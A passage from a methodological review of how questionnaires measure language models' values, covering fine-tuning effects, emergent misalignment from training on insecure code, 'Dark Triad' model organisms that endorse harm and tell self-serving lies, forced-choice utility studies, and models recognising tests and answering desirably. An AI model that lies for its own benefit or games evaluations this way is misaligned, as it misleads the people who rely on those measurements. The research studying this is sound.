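| Model, all answers raised | 5.3 | 3.5 | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Model, only benevolence raised | 5.3 | 3.0 | +1.15 | −1.15 |

In the first case, the model is closest to country B on the raw answers, at a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.71 for country A. Centring corrects this mistake. In the second case, the model appears closest to country C on both raw and centred scores. Centring alone can't justify the claim that it is closest to country C, because instruction tuning probably favours some values over others.

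The calculation also returns a nearest country even when every country is far away. Most of the 106 models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared with national populations lay far from every country. For such a model, naming the nearest country is misleading even if the measurements are perfect, because it suggests that the two are similar.

The biases that Meyer and colleagues found can't easily explain why the advanced models lay close together in that comparison, because biases that differ in direction from model to model would scatter them. A shared disposition could produce this cluster, but so could a shared habit of giving admirable answers. The comparison is therefore evidence that advanced models answer value questions similarly to each other and differently from any national population, but not that they hold values no population holds.

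A claim that a model's values are nearest to those of a particular country would be more convincing if it held up under a few simple checks. The researcher could repeat the calculation with half of the items, with a different value questionnaire and with the answer options in another order, and count how often the same country comes out nearest. If the answer changes from Sweden to Canada when half of the items are left out, the data don't support naming either. Adding reversed items and fictional characters to rate would help estimate the model's bias, provided that people in the countries had answered them too. The researcher should also report how the model's distance from its nearest country compares with the distances between neighbouring countries.

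## When fine-tuning changes a value score, have the values changed?

Researchers who evaluate training courses for people have faced this question for decades. Suppose a manager takes a leadership course and then rates her own leadership lower than before. She may have become a worse leader, but the course may also have raised her standards or changed her idea of what leadership is. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager named these possibilities alpha, beta and gamma change. Alpha change is a real change in the trait. In beta change, or recalibration, the person's standard for each point on the scale has moved. In gamma change, or redefinition, the person understands the construct differently. Recalibration can make a course look more or less effective than it was, so Bedeian and colleagues, in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, proposed a statistical technique for detecting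 and correcting it.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's benevolence score in the same three ways.

### Response-shift analysis

Health researchers have the same problem when patients rate their health before and after treatment. They use the term "response shift" for a change in how patients answer, and many look for it with Frans Oort's procedure, which uses the same factor model as an invariance test but compares two occasions instead of two groups. *Response shift in health-related quality of life measures* explains that each kind of shift changes a different parameter, so each corresponds to a different level of invariance. One kind, reprioritization, is a change in how strongly an item reflects the construct.

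| What changes | Name | Parameter that differs | Level that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait itself | True change (alpha) | Latent mean | None |
| The standard for each answer | Recalibration (beta) | Intercept, or residual variance | Scalar, or strict |
| How strongly an item reflects the construct | Reprioritization | Size of the loading | Metric |
| Which items reflect the construct at all | Reconceptualization (gamma) | A loading becomes zero, or stops being zero | Configural |

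The researcher first requires all loadings and intercepts to be equal on both occasions, according to *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*. If the model then fits significantly worse, they look for the items responsible. Finally, they can divide the change in an item's average into its sources, a step that *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* extends to items with only a few answer options:

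μ₂ − μ₁ = (ν₂ − ν₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)α₂ + λ₁(α₂ − α₁)

Here ν, λ and α are the item's intercept, its loading and the latent mean, and the subscripts mark the two occasions. Suppose the intercept rises from 1.0 to 1.3, the loading from 0.8 to 0.9 and the latent mean from 3.0 to 3.5. The item's average rises by 1.05, from 3.40 to 4.45. Recalibration accounts for 0.30 of this, the stronger loading for 0.35 and true change for 0.40. The split between recalibration and loading depends on where the analyst puts the zero of the latent variable. With the zero at the earlier latent mean, recalibration accounts for 0.60 and the loading for 0.05, but true change still accounts for 0.40.

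*Response shift after coronary revascularization* applied the procedure to heart patients' reports of their health before and after a treatment that restores blood flow. One loading changed, so that limits on everyday activities became a stronger indicator of physical health. One intercept also changed, so that patients reported less vitality than before at the same level of health. Both effects were small, at 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations.

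A control group helps show whether the treatment caused the shift. *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue* checked whether each shift also occurred in patients who had not received the therapy. For a language model, the equivalent is a second fine-tuning run on similar data without the ingredient under study.

Oort's procedure assumes that the items are effects of the construct, so it doesn't suit formative measures. It also misses a recalibration that raises every item in proportion to its loading, for the same reason that a scalar test does. Researchers who study people often skip invariance tests. *Fitting RI-CLPM Is Not Enough* (2026) reviewed studies that follow people over time and identified 597 variables that needed evidence of invariance between occasions. Only 35.8% had been tested, and 16.4% reached the scalar level.

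### When the whole rise is bias

Reverse-keyed items give a simpler way to separate a change in a trait from a general tendency to choose higher numbers. The table applies the trait and bias formulas of Meyer and colleagues to a model before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The reverse mean is the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before their scores are flipped.

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
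|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| After, if only the bias grew | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| After, if only the trait grew | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| After, if both grew | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

A researcher who used only forward items would report a rise of 0.5 in all three cases. In the first case, the trait hasn't changed and the bias has doubled.

An invariance test on both forward and reversed items would detect that shift. The PVQ has only forward items, so a test on it could pass and lead researchers to attribute the whole rise to the trait.

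The trait estimate can still be wrong, because it counts a habit of giving admirable answers as part of the trait. If fine-tuning taught a model that habit, the two means could also move to 4.5 and 2.5, and only evidence from outside the questionnaire could distinguish this from a change in the trait.

### Does the training data move the score?

If researchers change only the training data and the scores change, the data caused the difference. They can then ask what the model learned.

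Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic examples of following instructions. Among the examples related to their 11 topics, they classified 72.3% of WildChat's as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive. The models shifted toward the most common stance in their training data. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a small Llama model's share of neutral replies about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, that share rose by one point, while the share of supportive replies rose by 15.

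This is good evidence that the dataset shaped the models' replies. It is less clear whether the Alpaca model came to favour immigration, because synthetic datasets of this kind often lean towards agreeable answers, as Bhatia and colleagues point out. One of their questions is whether "we" should "close the gates and stop immigration", so a yes counts as opposition. If training on Alpaca only made the model more likely to say yes, its measured support for immigration should rise on questions where yes favours immigration and fall on questions like this one. Researchers could check for this by sorting the questions by whether yes favours immigration and comparing the two groups, as with forward and reverse-keyed items.

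Their other main finding, that preference optimization rarely changes values, needs some qualification. Most shifts were small across the three methods and two popular datasets they used. But one method, SimPO, raised supportive replies by 18 points on immigration and 27 on climate change. Both increases were larger than the 15-point rise on immigration from supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca.

The small shifts also reflect the data more than preference optimization itself. In the popular datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing reply. When the supportive reply was the preferred one, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on such pairs, raised support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy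 optimization, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, had almost no effect. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model's stances moved more.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more finely. They took American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, including 200 that divide Democrats and Republicans. They then built 11 training sets in which the share of one group's answers ran from 0% to 100%. Three base models went through five sequences of training. Each began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or with both in either order. The outcome was an agreement score,

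agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often.

The scores followed the training data and often exaggerated it. After supervised fine-tuning on the party questions, the Llama model's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture. The preference also extended, more weakly, to questions the training hadn't covered. On those questions, it changed mostly as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, then levelled off.

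A response bias, such as favouring the first option, can't easily explain why a model agrees with Democrats on almost every question after one fine-tuning mixture and on almost none after another, unless the Democratic answer nearly always or almost never comes first. Such a bias could contribute to the weaker results on new questions. The change didn't extend consistently to tests of social bias, so the study supports a claim about survey opinions, not about behaviour in general.

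Results from the later training stages help qualify the claim that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values permanently. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought the Llama model back to 0.5 from any starting point. DPO on a balanced mixture left it close to its initial preference, and shifting a model with an extreme preference required data with a clear majority of opposing answers.

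Checkpoints with the same agreement score could also respond very differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues tested Llama checkpoints that had two stages of training and ended up favouring Democrats. They either told the checkpoints to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, or reduced the parameter changes from the final stage. The next table shows the percentage of Democratic answers that became Republican.

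| Preference after the first stage | Told to switch | Final stage weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The 59% is unsurprising, since weakening the final stage should bring back the preference from the first stage. But the low 2% in the same row suggests that a model's training history also affects how it responds to instructions. A single score can't show these differences, even if it measures the model's current answers perfectly.

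Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the Llama checkpoints' answers to general tasks, including mathematics problems but no opinion questions. The smaller models' survey answers still moved towards their teacher checkpoint's side. Fine-tuning had therefore affected more than the checkpoints' answers to opinion questions, although the researchers again measured the result with the survey.

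### Can a base model give a meaningful starting score?

Liu and colleagues used three base models in their main experiments and reported no agreement scores for them before training. At that stage, the models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. The models hadn't yet learned to answer with an option number, so the researchers did not interpret these answers as preferences.

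Including them could have produced a spurious change in values. Suppose the first option is the Democratic answer on 60 questions and the Republican answer on 40. A model that always picks the first option scores 0.6 and looks slightly Democratic. If training on a balanced mixture then moves its score to 0.5, the model seems to have become less Democratic, but it has only learned to answer the questions. In response-shift terms, this resembles reconceptualization, because the answers reflected no opinion before training.

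In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They scored each model using the probability it gave to each numbered answer, averaged over both orders of the scale. The tuned versions scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons on benevolence, universalism and agreeableness, by 0.88 points on average. The average rise was 1.03 points for benevolence and universalism, which are Schwartz values measured on a six-point scale, and 0.56 points for agreeableness, a personality trait measured on a five-point scale.

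Presenting the scale in both orders keeps a position bias from pushing the average score up or down, but the average still doesn't measure values if the model ignores the portraits. A model that always picks the first option gets 1 in one order and 6 in the other, so it averages 3.5 on every portrait. If it then learns to read the portraits and gives benevolence a 5, its score rises by 1.5, even though the original 3.5 didn't measure how much it valued benevolence.

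One of the four pairs may fit this description. The table shows what percentage of the variation in the base model's PVQ ratings depended on which value an item measures. Random ratings would give about 23%.

| Model | Variation explained by value, before tuning | Change in benevolence | Change in universalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Gemma3-4B | 19% | +2.22 | +2.14 |
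| Gemma3-27B | 49% | +1.06 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | +1.05 | +1.06 |

Gemma3-4B had the largest rise, but its ratings before fine-tuning distinguished between the values no better than chance. Excluding this model lowers the average rise in the two values from 1.03 to 0.65. The other two rises of about one point need a different explanation.

A growing tendency to choose high numbers could explain part of the rise in PVQ scores. This bias would have its full effect on those scores but would nearly cancel out in the agreeableness score, because four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed. Agreeableness did rise less, but this is only weak evidence because the constructs and the scales also differ.

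Song and colleagues then checked whether the models' ordinary replies had changed in the same direction. They used 104 real questions from users and advice columns, each with five possible replies. The people who rated these replies had also completed value and personality questionnaires, so the researchers could tell which replies appealed to people with a given value. They then calculated the probability each model gave each reply. A model scores higher on benevolence if it gives more probability to replies that benevolent people identify with.

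These scores did not change in step with the questionnaire scores. After instruction tuning, they rose in seven of the 12 comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of 0.00. The tuning still had a consistent effect on the replies. The pattern of change across all ten values was similar from one pair of models to another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. Within a pair, the changes in the replies and in the questionnaire scores had an average similarity of −0.10.

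Instruction tuning therefore changed both the models' questionnaire answers and the replies they favoured, but in different ways. The mismatch is striking because people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with. A test of free conversation would be more conclusive, since the five replies were fixed in advance and the tuned models received plain prompts without their usual chat formatting. The PVQ result has another weakness. Tuning made ratings depend more on the value an item targets, but only when the wording made that value obvious. The rise of 0.88 is therefore not good evidence that these models became more benevolent towards users.

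Instruction tuning may partly change how a model expresses information it already has. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for evidence of this inside seven base models and their tuned versions. Their questionnaires covered personality, empathy and well-being, but not values. For each of 272 Taiwanese students, every model saw the student's actual answers to one questionnaire and predicted their answers to the others.

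They first tried to estimate the students' answers from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. This worked about equally well with and without tuning. For the largest model, Qwen 14B, correlations between the estimated scores matched the human pattern at 0.82 before tuning and 0.84 after.

The researchers then compared a model's activations for people who score high and low on each trait. The difference gives a direction for that trait, and traits that correlate in people should have similar directions. In the tuned Qwen 14B, the similarities between directions matched the human correlations at 0.66. The figure was 0.13 in the base version, and no base model exceeded 0.14. Among the tuned models, only the larger ones showed a clear match.

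Base models thus seem to contain much of the same information without organising it in this way. If so, some changes in questionnaire scores after tuning would be changes in how a model expresses that information. But Hsu and colleagues do not show that these directions produce the models' answers. The base Qwen 14B's answers exaggerated the human correlations even though its directions hardly matched them. The task also measured how well a model predicts other people, which is different from having a trait.

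### Narrow training and extreme answers

Training on a narrow topic can change how a model uses an answer scale even when the training contains no questionnaires. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on code with security flaws and another, for comparison, on secure code. Training on flawed code also makes models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The original model and both copies then answered a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on moral foundations, such as care and fairness, while playing 100 personas. GPT-4o also rated the alignment of each version's answers to open questions.

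| GPT-4o | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five answers at the ends of the scale | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Moral foundations answers at the ends of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Alignment rating of open answers, out of 100 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |

A shift towards the ends of the scale can change averages without changing any persona's relative position. Suppose fine-tuning moves every answer on a five-point scale 50% further from the midpoint. A persona that averaged 3.8 on agreeableness now averages 4.2, and one that averaged 2.2 now averages 1.8. If most personas were above the midpoint, the overall average rises. In a factor model, the loadings would also grow by 50%, and metric invariance would fail.

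Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect on the Big Five answers, but it more than doubled the share of extreme answers about moral foundations. A researcher therefore can't assume that harmless fine-tuning doesn't change how a model uses a scale, or that a check on one questionnaire applies to another.

A failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the shift, because all three versions of the model were right every time on a simple task that required looking up a number and returning it in the same format. But the insecure version was less consistent. For 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and moral question, its ten answers differed by at least four points on a six-point scale, compared with two for the version fine-tuned on secure code and none for the model before fine-tuning.

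The open answers are good evidence that insecure code changed the model's behaviour, because training on secure code did not lower the alignment rating. Costa and Vicente ran the same experiment on three other models. Without a persona, most of the versions trained on insecure code gave high questionnaire ratings to all the moral foundations, including care and fairness. Someone who looked only at those ratings might have missed the change in behaviour and concluded that the models cared as much about harm as before, or more.

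In *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give the questionnaire answers that earn the highest score for Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy. The smallest training set had only 36 items. They then tested the models on the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire that shares no items with the training sets.

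| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism items | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism items | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy items | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

The researchers adjusted the training items so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so learning to agree can't alone explain the change in scores. Copies trained to give the opposite answers scored below the untrained models on all three traits. Every training answer was extreme, so the models may also have learned to use the ends of the scale, but that habit alone wouldn't move the two sets of copies in opposite directions.

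The evidence that training induced a particular trait is much weaker. All three scores rose whichever trait the researchers trained, and psychopathy always rose the most. For example, the models trained on narcissism gained 1.04 points on narcissism but 1.20 on psychopathy. This looks like a general shift towards antisocial answers, and the separate scores add little information beyond that.

Results on other tasks support such a general shift. On moral dilemmas where neither consequences nor moral rules justify a harmful act, models trained on all three traits endorsed the harm 44.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for untrained models. On dilemmas where the harm serves a greater good, the rate rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. The two increases are almost identical, which a greater readiness to approve any proposed action would also produce. The trained models also told more self-serving lies,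 about 1.4 in three opportunities compared with 1.0 for untrained models. A readiness to approve actions may not explain the additional lies, but the models were still giving short answers to described situations.

Lulla and colleagues also gave the tests to 318 people and concluded that the models closely mirrored human antisocial profiles. For narcissism, the human benchmark is too weak to support this, because the other measures predicted people's narcissism scores slightly worse than guessing the average would have (R² = −0.09). To show that the traits have the same structure in people and models, the researchers would first need to establish configural invariance between them.

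### Which invariance tests are still possible?

None of these six studies tested invariance between checkpoints, even at the configural level. Most released code or data that would allow at least a partial test.

| Study | Construct | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stances on 11 topics | Whether questions on a topic shift together, and whether GPT-4o misclassifies some checkpoints' replies more often |
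| Liu and colleagues | Survey opinions | Differential item functioning between training methods |
| Song and colleagues | Schwartz's values and Big Five traits | Whether the items for one value shift together |
| Costa and Vicente | Moral foundations and Big Five traits of personas | All levels, with thresholds |
| Hsu and colleagues | Personality, empathy and well-being of simulated students | All levels, after generating the models' answers again |

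The main task for Bhatia and colleagues is to check the judge, GPT-4o. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. The overall agreement is reassuring, but an 8% error rate could still be 3% for one checkpoint and 13% for another. To find out, people would need to classify a larger sample from each checkpoint without knowing which checkpoint wrote each reply.

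Liu and colleagues trained three models on 11 mixtures, which produced 33 checkpoints for each training sequence and pair of groups. That is too few to fit a factor model of 200 questions. A researcher could instead compare checkpoints with the same agreement score and look for questions that DPO and supervised fine-tuning affect differently. Checkpoints from the same base model are not independent, so only large differences would be convincing.

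Song and colleagues have only four pairs of models, all of which answered without a persona. They could check whether the four benevolence portraits all rose by about the same amount, but they would need new data to test the loadings. In the Dark Triad study, each kind of training produced only seven models, which is too few for a multi-group analysis even with every answer to every item.

The persona studies come closest to a full test. Costa and Vicente have ten answers per item from each of 100 personas, for every version of GPT-4o. The usual guideline is 300 respondents, but the same personas answered each time, which makes a comparison more precise. Sixteen of the 44 Big Five items are reverse-keyed, so the researchers could also estimate how much of each change is bias. The study by Hsu and colleagues nearly meets the guideline with 272 students, each defined by a real student's answers.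 Anyone with the published code could have a base model and its tuned version answer for the same students, then compare the loadings and intercepts.

Both tests would concern simulated people and mostly constructs other than values. To learn whether instruction tuning raises benevolence, a researcher could give the same personas the PVQ with added reverse-keyed portraits. A copy of the model fine-tuned on neutral data would serve as a control. The researcher would also need to compare each checkpoint's answers without a persona and its advice to users, because the claim is about those.

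## Do larger models have different values, or do they answer tests differently?

Some researchers who compare small models with large ones report that values emerge as models grow. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They found that more capable models choose more consistently between outcomes and have preferences more similar to each other's. The study measured preferences between possible states of the world, not Schwartz's values.

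### How the forced-choice method works

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times with the order reversed.

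They then fitted a utility, a number for how much a model prefers an outcome, to all the choices. Their statistical model assumes that an outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ each time the model considers it. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent.

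In Mazeika and colleagues' NeurIPS version, the utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, became rarer and fell below 1% in the largest models. The spread of utilities among models with similar MMLU scores correlated with those scores at −0.98, so more capable models had more similar preferences.

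The pattern also held for open-ended questions without lettered options. The most capable models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire.

### What would invariance mean for choices?

Two models with the same utilities should choose x over y equally often, whatever their size, but only if they understand the outcomes in the same way and their choices are equally noisy.

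Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the first requirement. Their questions don't specify the state of the world before the outcome, so a model that answers as if cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to news of a cure. They therefore consider utilities from different models "not perfectly comparable", although they found little distortion in practice.

Noise is a more serious problem for the trend with model size. For example, a small and a large model could both have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for outcomes x, y and z, while the noise σ is 2 in the small model and 0.5 in the large one.

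| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses x over y | 64% | 92% |
| Chooses x over z | 76% | 99.8% |
| Three choices form a circle | 20% | 0.8% |

The large model looks far more coherent, yet both rank the outcomes identically.

Less noise also makes models look more alike. The correlation between two models' estimated utilities is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates. If the true correlation is 0.9 for every pair of models, the observed correlation is roughly 0.27 when both sets of estimates have a reliability of 0.3, and 0.81 when both have a reliability of 0.9.

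Researchers could correct for this by estimating each model's utilities twice, from differently worded questions. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, phrasing, punctuation and option labels, and inserted the questions into software-engineering logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but these checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The convergence result depends on how reliable the smallest models' utilities are, which these checks don't show.

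Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict utilities from a model's internal activations. The predictions were poor for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and good for one with 70 billion. But they had estimated those utilities from the same choices. If a small model's choices are mostly noise, its activations will predict the utilities poorly, whether or not it has preferences that it fails to express.

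Larger models do choose more coherently, which matters for safety because a model with consistent preferences could pursue them consistently. This doesn't establish that large models value different things from small ones. It is also uncertain why larger models' preferences converge. Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training text, but they mostly tested chat models, so similar training as assistants could also explain it.

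### Do the preferences survive a neutral option?

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries, using either a four-point scale that required a preference or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again rated lives unequally on the four-point scale, but it chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

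Khan and colleagues put 180 opinion questions to five models and found that reversing the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

The result with the neutral option is a strong objection to the claim about the value of lives, but it comes from one model and doesn't test the trend with size. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that GPT-4o may deny ranking lives when asked directly, and they regard the forced choices as evidence of a hidden ranking. On that view, the neutral option just lets the model give the answer its developers trained it to give.

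In the paper's own analysis of indifference, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. It therefore seems to answer "A" when the choice is close, and averaging over both orders correctly turns this into a 50–50 preference. Its forced choices between countries should also have averaged out at 50–50 if it were completely indifferent. They didn't, so it probably has some tendency to favour certain countries. But a slight tendency that it follows every time produces the same choices as a strong preference, so the forced choices can't show that it would sacrifice ten lives for one.

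*Utility Engineering* offered models no neutral option, and a later study suggests that this can affect how results change with capability. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined 16 values drawn from AI developers' published principles, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's values in two ways, by asking it to compare them directly and by recording its choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and then correlated the two rankings. For 16 models, they could also test whether this agreement rose with a general index of capability.

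| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between agreement and capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.20 | 0.47 |
| In direct comparisons only | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| In direct comparisons and dilemmas | −0.04 | 0.88 |

Only the format in the middle row suggests that more capable models act more in line with their stated values. Its p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is the strongest of three results from a small sample. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the direct comparisons, models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time, so some rankings depended on few decisive answers.

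### Do models act on these preferences?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 93.6% for Qwen3.5 9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, so coherent choices are no longer limited to very large models. Consistency was easier because most of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, and a model only had to prefer saving more people. On policy proposals, accuracy was 88.9% for both Qwen3.5 9B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2.

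They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three judge models compared the two versions without knowing which outcome each would fund.

The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Telling the models directly to make an effort produced the better version 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the prize.

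These results make coherent choices weaker evidence that a model has goals that guide its behaviour. A preference between outcomes might still influence a model's advice or decisions without improving its essays, and the seven models are too few to show whether that influence grows with size.

### When small models don't use the content

A weak model may pick the first option, or repeat the same number, because it can't follow the task. Suppose a model bases a share c of its choices on the outcomes and picks the first option the rest of the time. After averaging over both orders, the outcome it favours wins (1 + c) / 2 of the comparisons, which is 60% if c is 0.2 and 95% if c is 0.9. Preferences therefore seem to strengthen as models learn to do the task.

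Interpreting "always A" as indifference is convincing for GPT-4o because its answer changed when the sum of money changed. A model that answers "A" whatever the sum also scores 50–50, but that score doesn't reflect its preferences. MMLU has lettered options too, so a model that handles lettered options better may score higher on both capability and coherence.

Meyer and colleagues, who attributed most differences between models to response bias in their work on personality and risk, also looked at capability. Five models gave the same number for every personality item. They range from about 1 to 30 billion parameters, so size doesn't reliably predict whether a model will respond to the content.

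Across the 46 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models had only slightly less bias. The correlations between size and bias ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 for the five traits. None was significant, because with 46 models a correlation must be beyond about ±0.29. Size may still have a modest effect, but it would account for only about 2% to 6% of the differences in bias.

The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched individual people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their developers don't publish the models' sizes and may train them differently, so this is evidence about capability in a broad sense, not about the number of parameters.

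Even so, if the bias shrinks as models get larger, their values could appear to converge, because the bias raised some models' scores and lowered others'. If every model has a true benevolence of 4.5, and the bias is 0.6 points up or down in small models but 0.2 in large ones, small models will score between 3.9 and 5.1 on ordinary items and large models between 4.3 and 4.7.

### When larger models recognise the test

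Capability could also introduce a new distortion if stronger models infer what a questionnaire measures and give the admirable answer. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, in *Large language models show human-like social desirability biases in survey responses*. They found that models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each Big Five trait when the models were given more questions at once. Contreras describes this bias as increasing with capability. The models tested are now several generations old, so the result is better treated as a hypothesis about current systems than as a description of them.

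Song and colleagues, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested recognition more directly by showing models a questionnaire item and the definition of a value or trait, then asking whether the item measured it. The table gives the results as F1 scores, where 1 means no mistakes. The last column gives the correlation between the model's ranking of Schwartz's ten values on the PVQ and the ranking implied by which replies to users' questions it favoured.

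| Smaller → larger model | Recognises PVQ items | Recognises Big Five items | PVQ ranking matches replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, 4B → 27B | 0.49 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B → 72B | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3, 30B → 235B | 0.68 → 0.68 | 0.95 → 0.96 | −0.08 → 0.52 |

All six models recognised most items, but recognition of the value items rose with size in only one family, so there is little evidence that larger models are better than smaller ones at recognising what the PVQ measures. The models' scores for recognising values in the users' questions and replies were between 0.06 and 0.11. The study tested only whether models could identify a construct when prompted to. A model might recognise that it is taking a test without identifying the construct, or identify the construct without this affecting its answer.

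Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to make it less obvious which trait each one measured. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. If a model was consistent only because it recognised the trait, its answers to the rewritten items for that trait should be less alike than its answers to the originals.

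That happened clearly for the Big Five, where the share of variation that depended on the trait fell from 49% to 24%, with declines in all eight models. For Schwartz's values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, with declines in five of the eight models, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The disguise was also weaker for these values, since the recognition score dropped only from 0.70 to 0.63, compared with 0.85 to 0.68 for the Big Five.

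Some of the loss of consistency may instead arise because a description of a particular behaviour measures something narrower than a trait word does, which might make people's answers less consistent too. But answers to the rewritten questionnaires better matched the replies the models favoured, which would be surprising if the rewriting had only made the items worse.

### How can researchers tell the explanations apart?

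Any of these distortions could produce a smooth trend in questionnaire scores. In the table, models of three sizes answer benevolence items on a six-point scale. Their true benevolence is 4.5 in every row except the last.

| What changes with size | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers based on content: 30%, 60%, 90% | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Bias towards low numbers: −0.6, −0.3, 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
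| Share of items recognised and raised by one point: 10%, 40%, 70% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| True benevolence: 3.9, 4.2, 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

In the first row, answers based on position average 3.5, assuming the researcher averages over both directions of the scale. The score rises by 0.6 in every row, so a researcher with only these scores couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Reverse-keyed items would reveal the bias in the second row but not socially desirable answers. A model that ignores what the items say also averages 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones. Researchers therefore need a different check for each explanation.

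| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Small models ignore the content | They also fail control items with a clear right answer, and correcting for this removes the trend |
| Response bias shrinks | The trend disappears from the difference between ordinary and reversed items |
| Large models recognise the test | The trend weakens when researchers disguise the items, but not after equally extensive rewording that leaves the construct obvious |
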